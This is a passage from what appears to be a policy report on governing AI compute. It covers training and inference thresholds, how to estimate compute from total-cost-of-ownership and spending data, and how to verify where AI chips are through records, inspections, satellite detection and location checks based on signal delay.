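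This gap is more serious for some methods than for others. Post-training that uses little compute does little to undermine the threshold if the base model already exceeds it. Tülu's base model, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with four times the EU's threshold, so its developer already has the extra duties. Distillation is harder to deal with, because the student's total compute may be much smaller than its teacher's. A developer could also add reasoning training to a model somewhat below the threshold and still stay below it. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Training compute only has to rank models roughly for this to work, and it will as long as the leading developers apply the new methods to models from their largest pre-training runs.

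### Proposals to count inference

Reasoning at run time is the hardest case for a training threshold, because an operator can get better results from an unchanged model by using more compute on each answer. Erben and colleagues exclude this inference compute from their count because it is used after development, often under another company's control, and they think thresholds aimed at developers shouldn't cover it. They acknowledge that combining training and inference compute might be useful for other purposes.

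Some researchers now want rules for inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging rules, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to the compute a service uses after release. To illustrate the loophole this leaves, Ansari suggests that an ability which needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers directly might need only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. These figures are hypothetical, not measured, and the tradeoff would vary by task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

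Ansari classifies twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and concludes that fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. That rating means only that the underlying technology exists, and none of the twenty is adequate against a state determined to cheat. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater, who checked seven of them, was more cautious about two.

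Ansari also points to practical differences between inference and training. A cloud company can identify a customer who rents thousands of chips for months, but an inference service receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs. Monitoring those requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy than monitoring a training run does.

A rule that counted inference would have to specify which compute to count. A service's total compute mostly reflects how popular it is. The hypothetical service above could pass 10²⁵ operations in 50 days by answering simple questions. The compute spent on one task better indicates how much work the model does on it. With 100 billion active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, while a research task in which the model writes 10 million tokens takes at least 2 × 10¹⁸. In a daily total, that research task looks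 the same as 10,000 short answers. Operators that bill by the token already keep the records needed to distinguish large tasks from short answers, but a customer could still hide a large task by dividing it among many accounts.

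## What total-cost models reveal about compute

Data-centre operators choosing between accelerators such as the H100 and Gaudi 2 compare total cost of ownership (TCO) as well as speed. TCO covers buying, housing, powering and operating the equipment over its life. If spending reliably indicated compute, an auditor could also estimate a company's compute from the financial accounts it already has to keep.

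### What goes into the total

The biggest cost is usually the servers, including the host processors that prepare data for the accelerators and issue instructions to them. The operator also has to buy switches and cables to connect the servers, racks, power-delivery equipment and cooling. According to Kim and colleagues, networking, cooling and power equipment often cost as much as the chips, and sometimes more. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) states that memory alone can use 25–40% of a data centre's power.

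Kim and colleagues say that in most data centres the racks and other equipment cost more than the electricity, even after the operator spreads their price over several years. Each rack can supply only a limited amount of power, so chips that draw less save money mainly because more of them fit in a rack.

The price of compute depends on how quickly the owner writes off these costs and how often the hardware sits idle. If each accelerator accounts for $30,000 of server costs and $20,000 of infrastructure, writing off both over five years costs $10,000 a year. If the accelerator and its share of the cooling draw an average of 1 kilowatt, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds $876 a year, or 8% of the total. The accelerator then costs about $1.24 an hour, or $2.48 per busy hour if it is busy only half the time.

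### Comparing two systems that carry the same traffic

Suppose an operator can buy system A, which is cheap and slow, or system B, which is expensive and fast. Kim and colleagues compare what it would cost to handle the same traffic with each. They use these symbols:

- C_S is the cost of one B server, including its accelerators, host processors, storage and networking.
- C_I is the infrastructure cost of one B server, including electricity.
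- R_SC is the price of an A server divided by the price of a B server.
- R_Th is the throughput of an A server divided by that of a B server, on the task the operator cares about.
- N is the number of B servers that the traffic requires.

With system B, the operator pays N × (C_S + C_I). An A server does only R_Th times as much work, so the operator needs N ÷ R_Th of them. (The paper's text prints this fraction upside down, but its equation is right.) If both kinds of server need the same infrastructure, each A server costs C_S·R_SC + C_I. Dividing one total by the other cancels N:

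TCO of A ÷ TCO of B = (C_S·R_SC + C_I) ÷ (R_Th·(C_S + C_I)).

If an A server has 40% of the price and half the throughput of a B server, and C_S and C_I are equal, the ratio is (0.4 + 1) ÷ (0.5 × 2) = 1.4. System A costs 40% more for the same work, even though its servers are cheaper, because the operator needs twice as many of them and each takes up as much rack space and cooling as a B server.

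The two systems cost the same when the ratio is 1, which happens when

R_Th = (C_S·R_SC + C_I) ÷ (C_S + C_I).

With equal server and infrastructure costs, this simplifies to R_Th = (1 + R_SC) ÷ 2. A server at 40% of the price must therefore deliver at least 70% of the throughput, and a free server must deliver at least 50%. Kim and colleagues quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "even when the competitor's chips are free, it's not cheap enough". On these assumptions, he would be right about any competitor whose servers deliver less than half the throughput of Nvidia's.

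The break-even point depends heavily on infrastructure. If an A server's infrastructure costs R_IC times as much as a B server's, C_I in the numerator becomes C_I·R_IC. The table shows the throughput that an A server at 40% of the price needs to break even.

| Infrastructure's share of B's total cost | Infrastructure cost of an A server, relative to B | Break-even throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | the same | 55% |
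| 50% | the same | 70% |
| 75% | the same | 85% |
| 50% | half | 45% |

In the last row, an A server with half of B's throughput is the cheaper choice, because twice as many fit in a rack.

Which chip is more cost-effective also depends on the task. In decode, the Gaudi 2 generates text about as fast as the H100, so it is more cost-effective at any lower price. In prefill, it can be half as fast. If the infrastructure for either server costs as much as an H100 server, and both servers hold the same number of chips, the Gaudi 2 could then break even only if its servers were free. This comparison probably overstates the Gaudi 2's costs a little, because it drew 460–490 watts in most of Kim and colleagues' matrix tests, compared with 690 for the H100, so its infrastructure should cost less.

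### Google's TPU and performance per watt

Outsiders rarely see the costs that go into such a formula. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, described the accelerator Google had been using since 2015. They called total cost of ownership (TCO) the best cost measure for a data centre, but Google wouldn't let them publish what it paid for chips or anything that would let readers work it out. They used performance per watt instead, because power is correlated with TCO.

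The TPU's advantage over the GPU in work per watt depends on whether the host server's power is counted. On Google's own mix of programs, a server with four TPUs did about 7.7 times as much work as one with eight of Nvidia's K80 GPU dies. The TPU server had a rated power of 861 watts and the GPU server 1,838, so the TPU server did about 16 times as much work per watt. Both ratings include 504 watts for the host. Subtracting that leaves 357 watts for the TPUs and 1,334 for the GPUs, and the TPU's advantage rises to about 29 times. With an unweighted average of the programs, the advantage is 14 times with the host included and 25 times without it.

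Google used the higher pair to justify building its own chip. That makes sense for a company that already has servers with room for extra cards. A company building a data centre from scratch has to buy the hosts too, so the lower pair is closer to its real costs. The choice of pair matters more for more efficient accelerators, because the host accounts for a larger share of the power.

### The storage and network around the accelerators

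*AI Tax* (Richins, Doshi and colleagues, 2020) examines the equipment that accelerators depend on. Its main example is a face-recognition service that splits video into frames, finds faces and identifies them. Servers called brokers store the images and pass them from one stage to the next. When the researchers simulated AI steps running eight times as fast, the brokers' storage could no longer keep up, and delays grew without limit.

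In the paper's cost model, a data centre with 1,024 identical servers costs $12.9 million a year over a three-year life: $10.2 million for servers, $1.3 million for the network and $1.4 million for power. The servers doing the AI work need only 4% of the network's capacity, so most of it would sit unused. A second design gives those servers slower connections and puts cheaper processors and extra drives in the brokers. It costs $10.8 million a year, 16.6% less, and can handle AI steps that run 32 times as fast.

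The study provides little information about what accelerators cost, because its servers contain none. The researchers emulated the 32-fold speed-up, so their cost figures include nothing for it. The study shows that two data centres doing the same AI work can differ in cost by a sixth because of the equipment around the chips. An auditor who converted both budgets into compute at the same rate would therefore misestimate at least one of them.

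### Recent comparisons of TPUs, Trainium and MTIA

*Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* compares rental costs for a small training job. Four TPU v5p chips took 3.34 hours at $16.80 an hour, costing $56, while two H100s took 5.39 hours at $22.12 an hour, costing $119. The paper concludes that the TPUs were 2.12 times cheaper, but the comparison favours them. The TPU run used a compiler, while the GPU run had its compiler switched off, which usually slows training. The TPU-trained model also solved fewer of the test problems on a typical first attempt, 64% compared with 70% for the GPU-trained model. The paper has a section on total cost of ownership, but Google's list prices are what a customer pays, including Google's profit, so they don't show what either system costs to own.

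The same problem affects Amazon's claims about Trainium, its in-house accelerator. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports Amazon's figure of 30–40% better price-performance than comparable GPU instances. If the figure is right, a customer would pay 23–29% less for the same work. But Amazon sets the rent for both, so it could produce that result by pricing Trainium low to win customers.

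The most informative comparison comes from Meta, which owns the chips. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MTIA 2i reduced total cost of ownership by an average of 44% compared with GPUs on the models Meta had launched on it. Most of these are recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. The 44% doesn't apply to large language models such as Llama 3 70B, because the chip is unsuitable for them.

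One important model at first delivered half as much performance per dollar of TCO on the chip as on GPUs. After about eight months of changes to the model and the software, it delivered 1.8 times as much as on GPUs. An early test would have made the chip look like a bad investment.

Coburn and colleagues compare MTIA with GPUs on nine models. MTIA's performance per dollar of TCO was 1.33 to 2.1 times that of GPUs, and its performance per watt was 0.8 to 1.21 times. On four of the nine models, MTIA was worse than GPUs per watt but better per dollar, so Google's substitute measure, performance per watt, would have wrongly ranked it below GPUs.

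Dividing relative performance per dollar by relative performance per watt gives relative watts per dollar. The result is between 1.66 and 1.75 for all nine models, which means that MTIA costs Meta about 40% less per watt than its GPUs do. Readers can therefore work out the ratio of the two costs, although Meta has published neither. Google presumably wanted to prevent this kind of deduction.

Meta says that a server with 24 MTIA chips performs about as well as one with eight GPUs, so R_Th in Kim's formula is close to 1. Performance per watt is also similar, which suggests similar infrastructure costs. Nearly all of the 44% saving must then come from cheaper servers, which is possible only if servers make up at least 44% of the GPU system's total cost. If an MTIA server costs half as much as a GPU server, that share would have to be 88%.

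Another paper about Meta's hardware supports the higher share. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) compares AMD's MI350X with Nvidia's B200 on ten production models. The B200 does more work per watt, but the paper says that equipment purchases dominate the total cost of ownership, that power is a small part of it, and that the MI350X's lower total determines what Meta installs. Neither paper publishes the underlying prices, so outsiders can't check the conclusions.

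### From a budget to a range of operations

An auditor can turn the calculation round and start from spending:

operations = (budget ÷ cost per accelerator) × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × lifetime in seconds.

Suppose a company's accounts show that it spent $1 billion on a data centre full of H100s, including the building, power and cooling equipment. The auditor knows neither the price the company negotiated, nor how long it will keep the chips, nor how hard it will run them. For the middle estimate, take the $50,000 per accelerator from the earlier example, a life of five years and an average utilisation of 30%, counting idle time as zero. The budget buys 20,000 accelerators, and in BF16 they perform

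20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 1.58 × 10⁸ ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

The table varies one input at a time and then all three together. The lifetimes of three, five and eight years come from *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of second-hand GPUs. The other ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Low case | High case | Total operations | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per accelerator | $70,000 | $35,000 | 6.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2 |
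| Lifetime | 3 years | 8 years | 5.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 |
| Average utilisation | 5% | 50% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| All three | | | 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 53 |

Utilisation is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate. Even if the company handed over every invoice and a firm retirement date, the estimate would span a factor of ten. The low case's 5% utilisation isn't extreme for a service that answers users quickly, and small training jobs can fall below it. In the Gemma comparison, the two H100s processed 486 tokens per second. That job adjusted only a small set of added weights, so it took about 4 operations per parameter per token, and utilisation was about 3%. An auditor who assumed the 40% typical of a large training run would have overestimated the job's compute by a factor of 13.

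Hardware lifetime matters even if the auditor only wants to know about a single year, because company accounts often show annual depreciation rather than the original price. A charge of $200 million a year could mean $600 million of equipment with a three-year life or $1.2 billion with a six-year life, so doubling the assumed lifetime doubles the estimated number of chips.

An auditor can still answer some questions with a range this wide. If a company has spent only $1 million on such equipment, it owns at most about 29 H100s at the lowest price in the table. Even running nonstop at peak FP8 speed for six months, they would perform 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company can't have trained a model above the threshold on those chips in that time. It could have rented other chips, so the auditor would need to check its cloud bills too.

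### From rent to chip-hours

Estimating GPU-hours from a cloud bill requires no assumption about hardware lifetime, but it does require the hourly price. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gives a cost of $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. The architecture formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training, or a third of what the chips could have done in BF16. An auditor who saw only the total cost and divided it by the $11.06 per GPU-hour in the Gemma comparison would get 504,000 hours, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

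Large customers who commit to long rentals pay much less than list price, and researchers have to guess how much of the rental price is profit. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses the lowest long-term rates found from one provider and assumes that a third of the price is markup. This works for the paper's purpose, which is to compare GPUs, because the same assumption applies to all of them. But any error in the markup would directly affect an estimate of a provider's absolute costs.

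### From electricity to operations

Electricity use is a physical quantity that negotiated discounts don't change. Kim and colleagues recorded power as well as speed in their matrix tests. The H100 and the Gaudi 2 performed 1.3 to 1.8 trillion operations per joule on large FP8 multiplications, but the H100 performed only 0.6 trillion on the smallest square matrices.

Suppose a cluster's chips draw 10 megawatts for 90 days, or 7.8 × 10¹³ joules. At 1.7 trillion operations per joule, they perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Decode is far less efficient. With only eight requests in a batch, the H100 reached 17 teraFLOP/s on a typical multiplication. If it draws 400 watts, it performs about 0.04 trillion operations per joule, and the same electricity yields 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, fewer by a factor of 40.

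Power can also stay the same while the amount of arithmetic changes. The H100 drew 690 watts when multiplying matrices with 2,048 rows and columns and also when multiplying matrices twice that size, but it did a third more operations per second with the larger matrices.

Google's first TPU was a more extreme case. Jouppi and colleagues found that it used 88% of its full-load power at 10% load. An auditor who assumed that power was proportional to work would have overestimated the work by a factor of almost nine. At the same load, the K80 used 66% of its full-load power and Intel's Haswell server processor used 56%. Google blamed the TPU's result on a rushed design that left out energy-saving features, so newer chips may well do better, but an auditor would have to test each chip model to find out.

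Electricity supply capacity is an even less reliable guide to compute than electricity use. After six months of running MTIA 2i, Meta cut the power it set aside for each rack by nearly 40%, because its first estimates had been too cautious. A data centre with the same supply could then hold about 1.7 times as many racks, and an inspector who estimated the number of racks from the original power allowance would miss about four in ten of them.

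### In-house chips, negotiated prices and mixed workloads

In the billion-dollar example, the auditor at least knew that the company had bought H100s. Even identifying the chip and its price is hard when a company designs its own. Meta (2026) gives detailed specifications for MTIA 300, a chip for training recommendation models, including its 216 gigabytes of memory and 12 network interfaces, but not its cost. The chip has no market price because nobody sells it. Its cost to Meta includes years of engineering salaries, and the amount per chip depends on how many Meta makes. Techzine reports that Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but that figure is too imprecise to calculate the amount per chip.

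A chip's generation matters as much as its price. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Google's TPU v5p has a peak BF16 speed of 459 teraFLOP/s, and its TPU v7 reaches 2,307. An auditor who knew how many TPUs Google had but not which kind could misestimate their total peak speed by a factor of five.

Old hardware can widen the range further. *DumpsterCluster* compares a single B200, at $75,000, with 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU from 2017, at $60 each. The V100s cost $7,680 in total and generated text with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about 3.6 times as fast, or 35 times the output per dollar spent on GPUs. With a 70-billion-parameter model the advantage was 3.2 times. These figures exclude electricity. At their rated 300 watts each, the V100s would use about $34,000 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than four times their purchase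 price. A B200 drawing 1 kilowatt would use about $900 worth, or 1% of its price. Electricity is a small part of the total cost for new chips but most of it for cheap old ones, so no fixed ratio between equipment spending and power bills works for both.

Large companies also mix chips and workloads. Meta says it combines its own accelerators with ones it buys, and both its GPUs and its MTIA chips run recommendation models. These models need little arithmetic for their size. More than 99% of a model's parameters can be in lookup tables, from which the program reads a few entries at a time, and the accelerators spend much of their time exchanging data. A billion dollars of hardware therefore performs far fewer operations running these models than training a language model. Meta's accounts don't show how much it spent on each workload.

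Changes in demand add more uncertainty. Coburn and colleagues say that Meta has to keep a substantial reserve of chips for busy periods, which leaves many underused the rest of the time. A developer training one large model has no such peaks and can keep its chips busy continuously. The two companies could own the same number of chips, but one could do several times as much computation as the other.

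### Separate thresholds for cost and compute

Cost is a poor way to estimate compute, but *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, argues that regulators should use both a cost threshold and a compute threshold. A rule would apply to any model that met either one.

The paper mainly argues that developers can trade compute for money and vice versa. If a rule set only a compute threshold, a developer could stay below it by paying experts to write its training data, which is expensive but takes no compute. If the rule set only a cost threshold, the developer could generate the data with a model instead, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. The paper adds that each threshold is a safeguard in case the other figure is wrong or fraudulent. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute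 they took, but it has an invoice showing what they cost.

The strongest argument for a cost threshold concerns distillation, which a compute count handles badly. When a developer distils another model by buying its outputs, a regulator can at least check the invoice. But some distillation involves no purchase. *Practical Principles* criticises DeepSeek for quoting less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 when the model had also learned from R1, another DeepSeek model. DeepSeek didn't have to buy R1's outputs, so there was no invoice, and a cost threshold would work only if it included the cost of developing the teacher model.

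The proposal's definition of development is a more serious problem because it excludes human labour, operations and the purchase of hardware. A developer that rents chips would count the rent, which covers the provider's hardware and operations, while one that owns its chips might count almost nothing for the same training run. Excluding labour also weakens the paper's example, since expert-written data might count if it came from a contractor but not if the developer's employees wrote it.

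A regulator could fix the first problem by valuing every developer's chip-hours at a standard price. *Practical Principles* similarly suggests using market values where exact figures are unavailable. But for work done on the developer's own chips, chip-hours at a standard price are another measure of compute. The cost threshold would then add information only about what the developer bought from others, mainly data, labelling and access to models. A compute count misses these purchases, so a threshold covering only outside purchases might achieve most of the paper's aims with fewer accounting disputes.

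Falling prices can also create a loophole in rules that set both a compute and a cost threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. At 40% utilisation in BF16, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours. If renting an H100 cost less than about $1.42 an hour, a developer could have exceeded 10²⁶ operations without the law applying. Joining the two tests with "or", as *Practical Principles* proposes, avoids this loophole. But a small model trained on expensive medical records could then be covered just because of what the data cost.

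### Checking a declaration against the accounts

A cost model is most useful to an auditor for checking a figure that the operator has already declared. Suppose the company that spent $1 billion declares only 5,000 H100s. That is $200,000 each, almost three times the highest cost in the table above. The company may have paid for chips that haven't arrived, or for a building with room to expand. It may also have 10,000 chips that it didn't declare. The auditor can ask for delivery records and compare the electricity bill with the roughly 5 megawatts that 5,000 accelerators should need. If the company instead declared 40,000 H100s, the cost would be $25,000 each, and the auditor would want to know whether it had leased some of them or bought them second-hand.

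This test is good at finding large discrepancies in the number of chips. A company that hid 5% of its accelerators would pass, because prices ordinarily vary by much more than that. The test would also miss a company that bought its hidden chips through another firm, unless the auditor could see that firm's accounts too.

The accounts show even less about what the chips did. The hardware and the building cost the same whether a company trains models or serves them, and the electricity bill doesn't reliably distinguish the two. The accounts don't provide the missing utilisation figure either. As He points out, a TCO model can't show that a workload is inefficient, because it takes technical efficiency as an input.

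## Finding out which chips exist and where they are

Comparing a company's declared accelerators with its spending may show that thousands are missing, but not which ones or where they went. To find out, a verifier needs an inventory of each chip's type, serial number, owner and location. The verifier can also add up the chips' total capacity from the inventory, using a rating such as TPP for each type.

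Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international agreement on AI hardware into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that owners don't misuse known chips. The third task depends on the first two, because a verifier can only monitor the use of chips it knows about. But when Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task, they found that the proposals concentrate on misuse.

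### Production and sales records

New chips are easiest to count at the factory, because so few factories make them. TSMC, which makes almost all advanced logic chips, also dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could follow every new accelerator from fabrication to installation in a data centre, and that governments could halt production if the tracking failed.

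Production records establish how many chips of each type exist, and a verifier can check them against memory sales. Suppose an accelerator needs six stacks of HBM, its maker declares an output of one million, and the memory companies delivered 6.6 million stacks for it. The extra stacks are enough for another 100,000 accelerators. Some may have been wasted in packaging, but the verifier would want to see the scrap records.

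Sales records connect the chips to their owners. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it, and the facilities Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips.

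Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, and it assumes that no company with known chips has put any of them in an undeclared building.

Records become less reliable once chips change hands. C4ADS, an American non-profit, searched trade and procurement documents for Nvidia chips going to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, it found 56 chips worth $1.7 million in Chinese research institutions' contracts over about half a year, and $13.4 million worth of chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and its largest category was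 purchases through shell companies, whose real owners are hard to identify. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Trade documents seem to be better evidence of smuggling routes than of the number of chips smuggled.

Serial numbers link these records to physical chips. Without them, an operator could show inspectors the same chips at two sites. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a central registry of chips. If owners had to register every transfer, an inspector who found a chip somewhere other than its registered site would know something was wrong.

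### Operators' statements and inspections

The easiest evidence to obtain is the operator's own statement. It proves little by itself, but it commits the operator to a figure that others can test. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests comparing a customer's declared use with public records of its business, and searching company filings for hidden owners before a sale. These checks can stop a bad sale, but they don't show where the chips go afterwards.

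A site inspection establishes that specific chips were in a given place on a given day. The inspector can check a random sample instead of every serial number. If a site should hold 10,000 chips and 500 are missing, asking to see about 60 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only ten are missing, the inspector needs to ask for about 2,600 to have the same chance.

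IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting within six months that a random chip had been diverted, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per visit and $2.50 per chip. The number of visits needed depends heavily on how concentrated the chips are. If auditors picked equally sized sites at random, 420 visits in six months would give each site a 95% chance of a visit only if there were about 140 sites or fewer, each with at least 7,000 chips. Chips scattered over thousands of small sites would cost much more to check.

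An operator who knows when auditors are coming can bring chips back beforehand, or move undeclared ones away. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, raises this objection to the "periodic" audits in the American bill. The objection is sound, although the word "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits.

On-site inspections take so much labour that Avellar recommends reserving them for high-risk exports. Video inspections, in which the auditor directs someone with a camera around the building, are cheaper but easier to stage, and an operator could now generate false footage with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security lacks the staff and technology to do much more checking itself. Avellar therefore proposes that exporters or independent auditors do some of it, although there is not yet a system for accrediting such auditors.

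### Searching for undeclared facilities

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. To find others, a verifier can look for cooling equipment and electricity use, the two things that distinguish a data centre from the outside. Both are harder to recognise at smaller facilities. The table's figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten, except those in the last column, which show how long H100s at 40% utilisation in BF16 would take to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

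| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and supermarkets | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the facility fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

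In one test of satellite images, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. From this result, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records don't help much with smaller sites because there are so many of them. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories also draw a steady load day and night, so they can be mistaken for data centres.

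These limits apply to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if its owner tried to hide it, although this would be difficult at the top of that range. One of the eight proposals would require monitoring of any cluster bigger than 16 H100s. Satellites couldn't detect clusters that small, so the rule would depend almost entirely on tracking chips from the factory.

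### Measuring distance by signal delay

A verifier can also check a declared chip's location remotely. Satellite navigation is unsuitable because people can fake the signals, which often don't reach the inside of a data centre anyway. Most proposals instead use trusted servers at known places, called landmarks, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The check has four steps:

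1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives.
4. The verifier looks up the chip's public key in a registry and uses it to check the signature.

The number must be new each time, or someone could record an old reply and play it back. The verifier then calculates

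maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, so a limit that holds for any kind of link has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises it to 1,500 kilometres.

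The true distance is usually much shorter because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment delays the signal, and the chip needs time to sign. An operator can make a nearby chip appear far away by adding more delay, but can't make a distant chip appear near because they can't make the signal travel faster.

Suppose a company has a licence to keep its chips in Singapore. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in China. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be in China, or it could be nearby on a slow network. The verifier can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, or add landmarks elsewhere and find the area that is within range of all of them.

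CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, 20 miles adds only a third of a millisecond to the round-trip delay. Checks with this accuracy can distinguish Singapore from China, but they can't distinguish Hong Kong from the neighbouring mainland city of Shenzhen or show that a chip has moved to another building in the same city.

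### Protected keys and missing replies

The timer shows only how far away the sender of a reply could be, so the signature is supposed to show that the sender is the chip itself. If somebody copied the chip's key onto an ordinary computer near the landmark, that computer could answer for a chip thousands of kilometres away. The key must therefore stay inside the chip, even when the owner has physical access to the chip for years.

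Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with such access might extract the key. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware, and report re-identifying chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. These results are preliminary, because a registry would have to tell millions of chips apart.

A check also produces no reading if the chip has no power or network connection. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. Landmarks could not have located any of these chips while they were boxed. Avellar identifies shipping and warehousing as the method's main blind spot.

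A missing reply from a registered chip can still be useful, because the verifier knows the chip should have answered. But chips also stop replying when they break or when the operator moves or replaces them. If 2% of a million registered chips were offline in a given week for innocent reasons, the verifier would have 20,000 cases to explain. It would probably have to look for patterns, such as a whole shipment that never came online. Avellar suggests using signal checks to choose which sites to inspect by video or in person.

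### Weaker signals from chips and models

Outsiders can sometimes find chips through signals that nobody designed for verification. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at internet addresses registered in China. The GPUs' operators had left monitoring software open to the internet, which showed each GPU's exact model and unique identifier. The GPUs included 374 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, 32 of them B300s, which need a US export licence.

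The identifiers are good evidence that the chips exist. The addresses are weak evidence of their location because, as Lava acknowledged, traffic can pass through a relay in China while the hardware sits elsewhere. A landmark check, which measures the response delay from a known location, would be stronger evidence because a relay can only lengthen the delay and so can't make the chips seem closer than they are.

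Published models can also contain traces of the chips that trained them. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes work by a group called UnemploymentLabs. Before training, software fills a model with pseudo-random numbers, dividing the work among the chip's processor blocks. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 blocks and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so the pattern of numbers differs. The researchers matched several Chinese models to Blackwell chips. They say the method can't show where the chips were or how the developers got access to them, and it only works on models whose weights are public.

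### What location checks cost

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared ways to check where chips are. It found signal-based checks the cheapest, according to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review also describes them as harder to evade than the other options under the American bill, which include visits to data centres and sworn statements by companies.

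The IAPS estimates support the same conclusion. IAPS expects a software-only delay system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while the inspections described above would cost $2.5 million a year for every million chips. The comparison is slightly unfair to inspections, because someone would still have to investigate each missing or late reply, whereas an inspector who finds an empty rack has already done much of that work. The cost of a signal system would depend on how often replies were missing or late.

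### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations said the changes to the Act were minimal. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century.

The version of the Act that a House committee approved in March, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad or change hands there. As far as practicable, the mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and on-site audits count. The department could therefore choose audits instead of signal checks.

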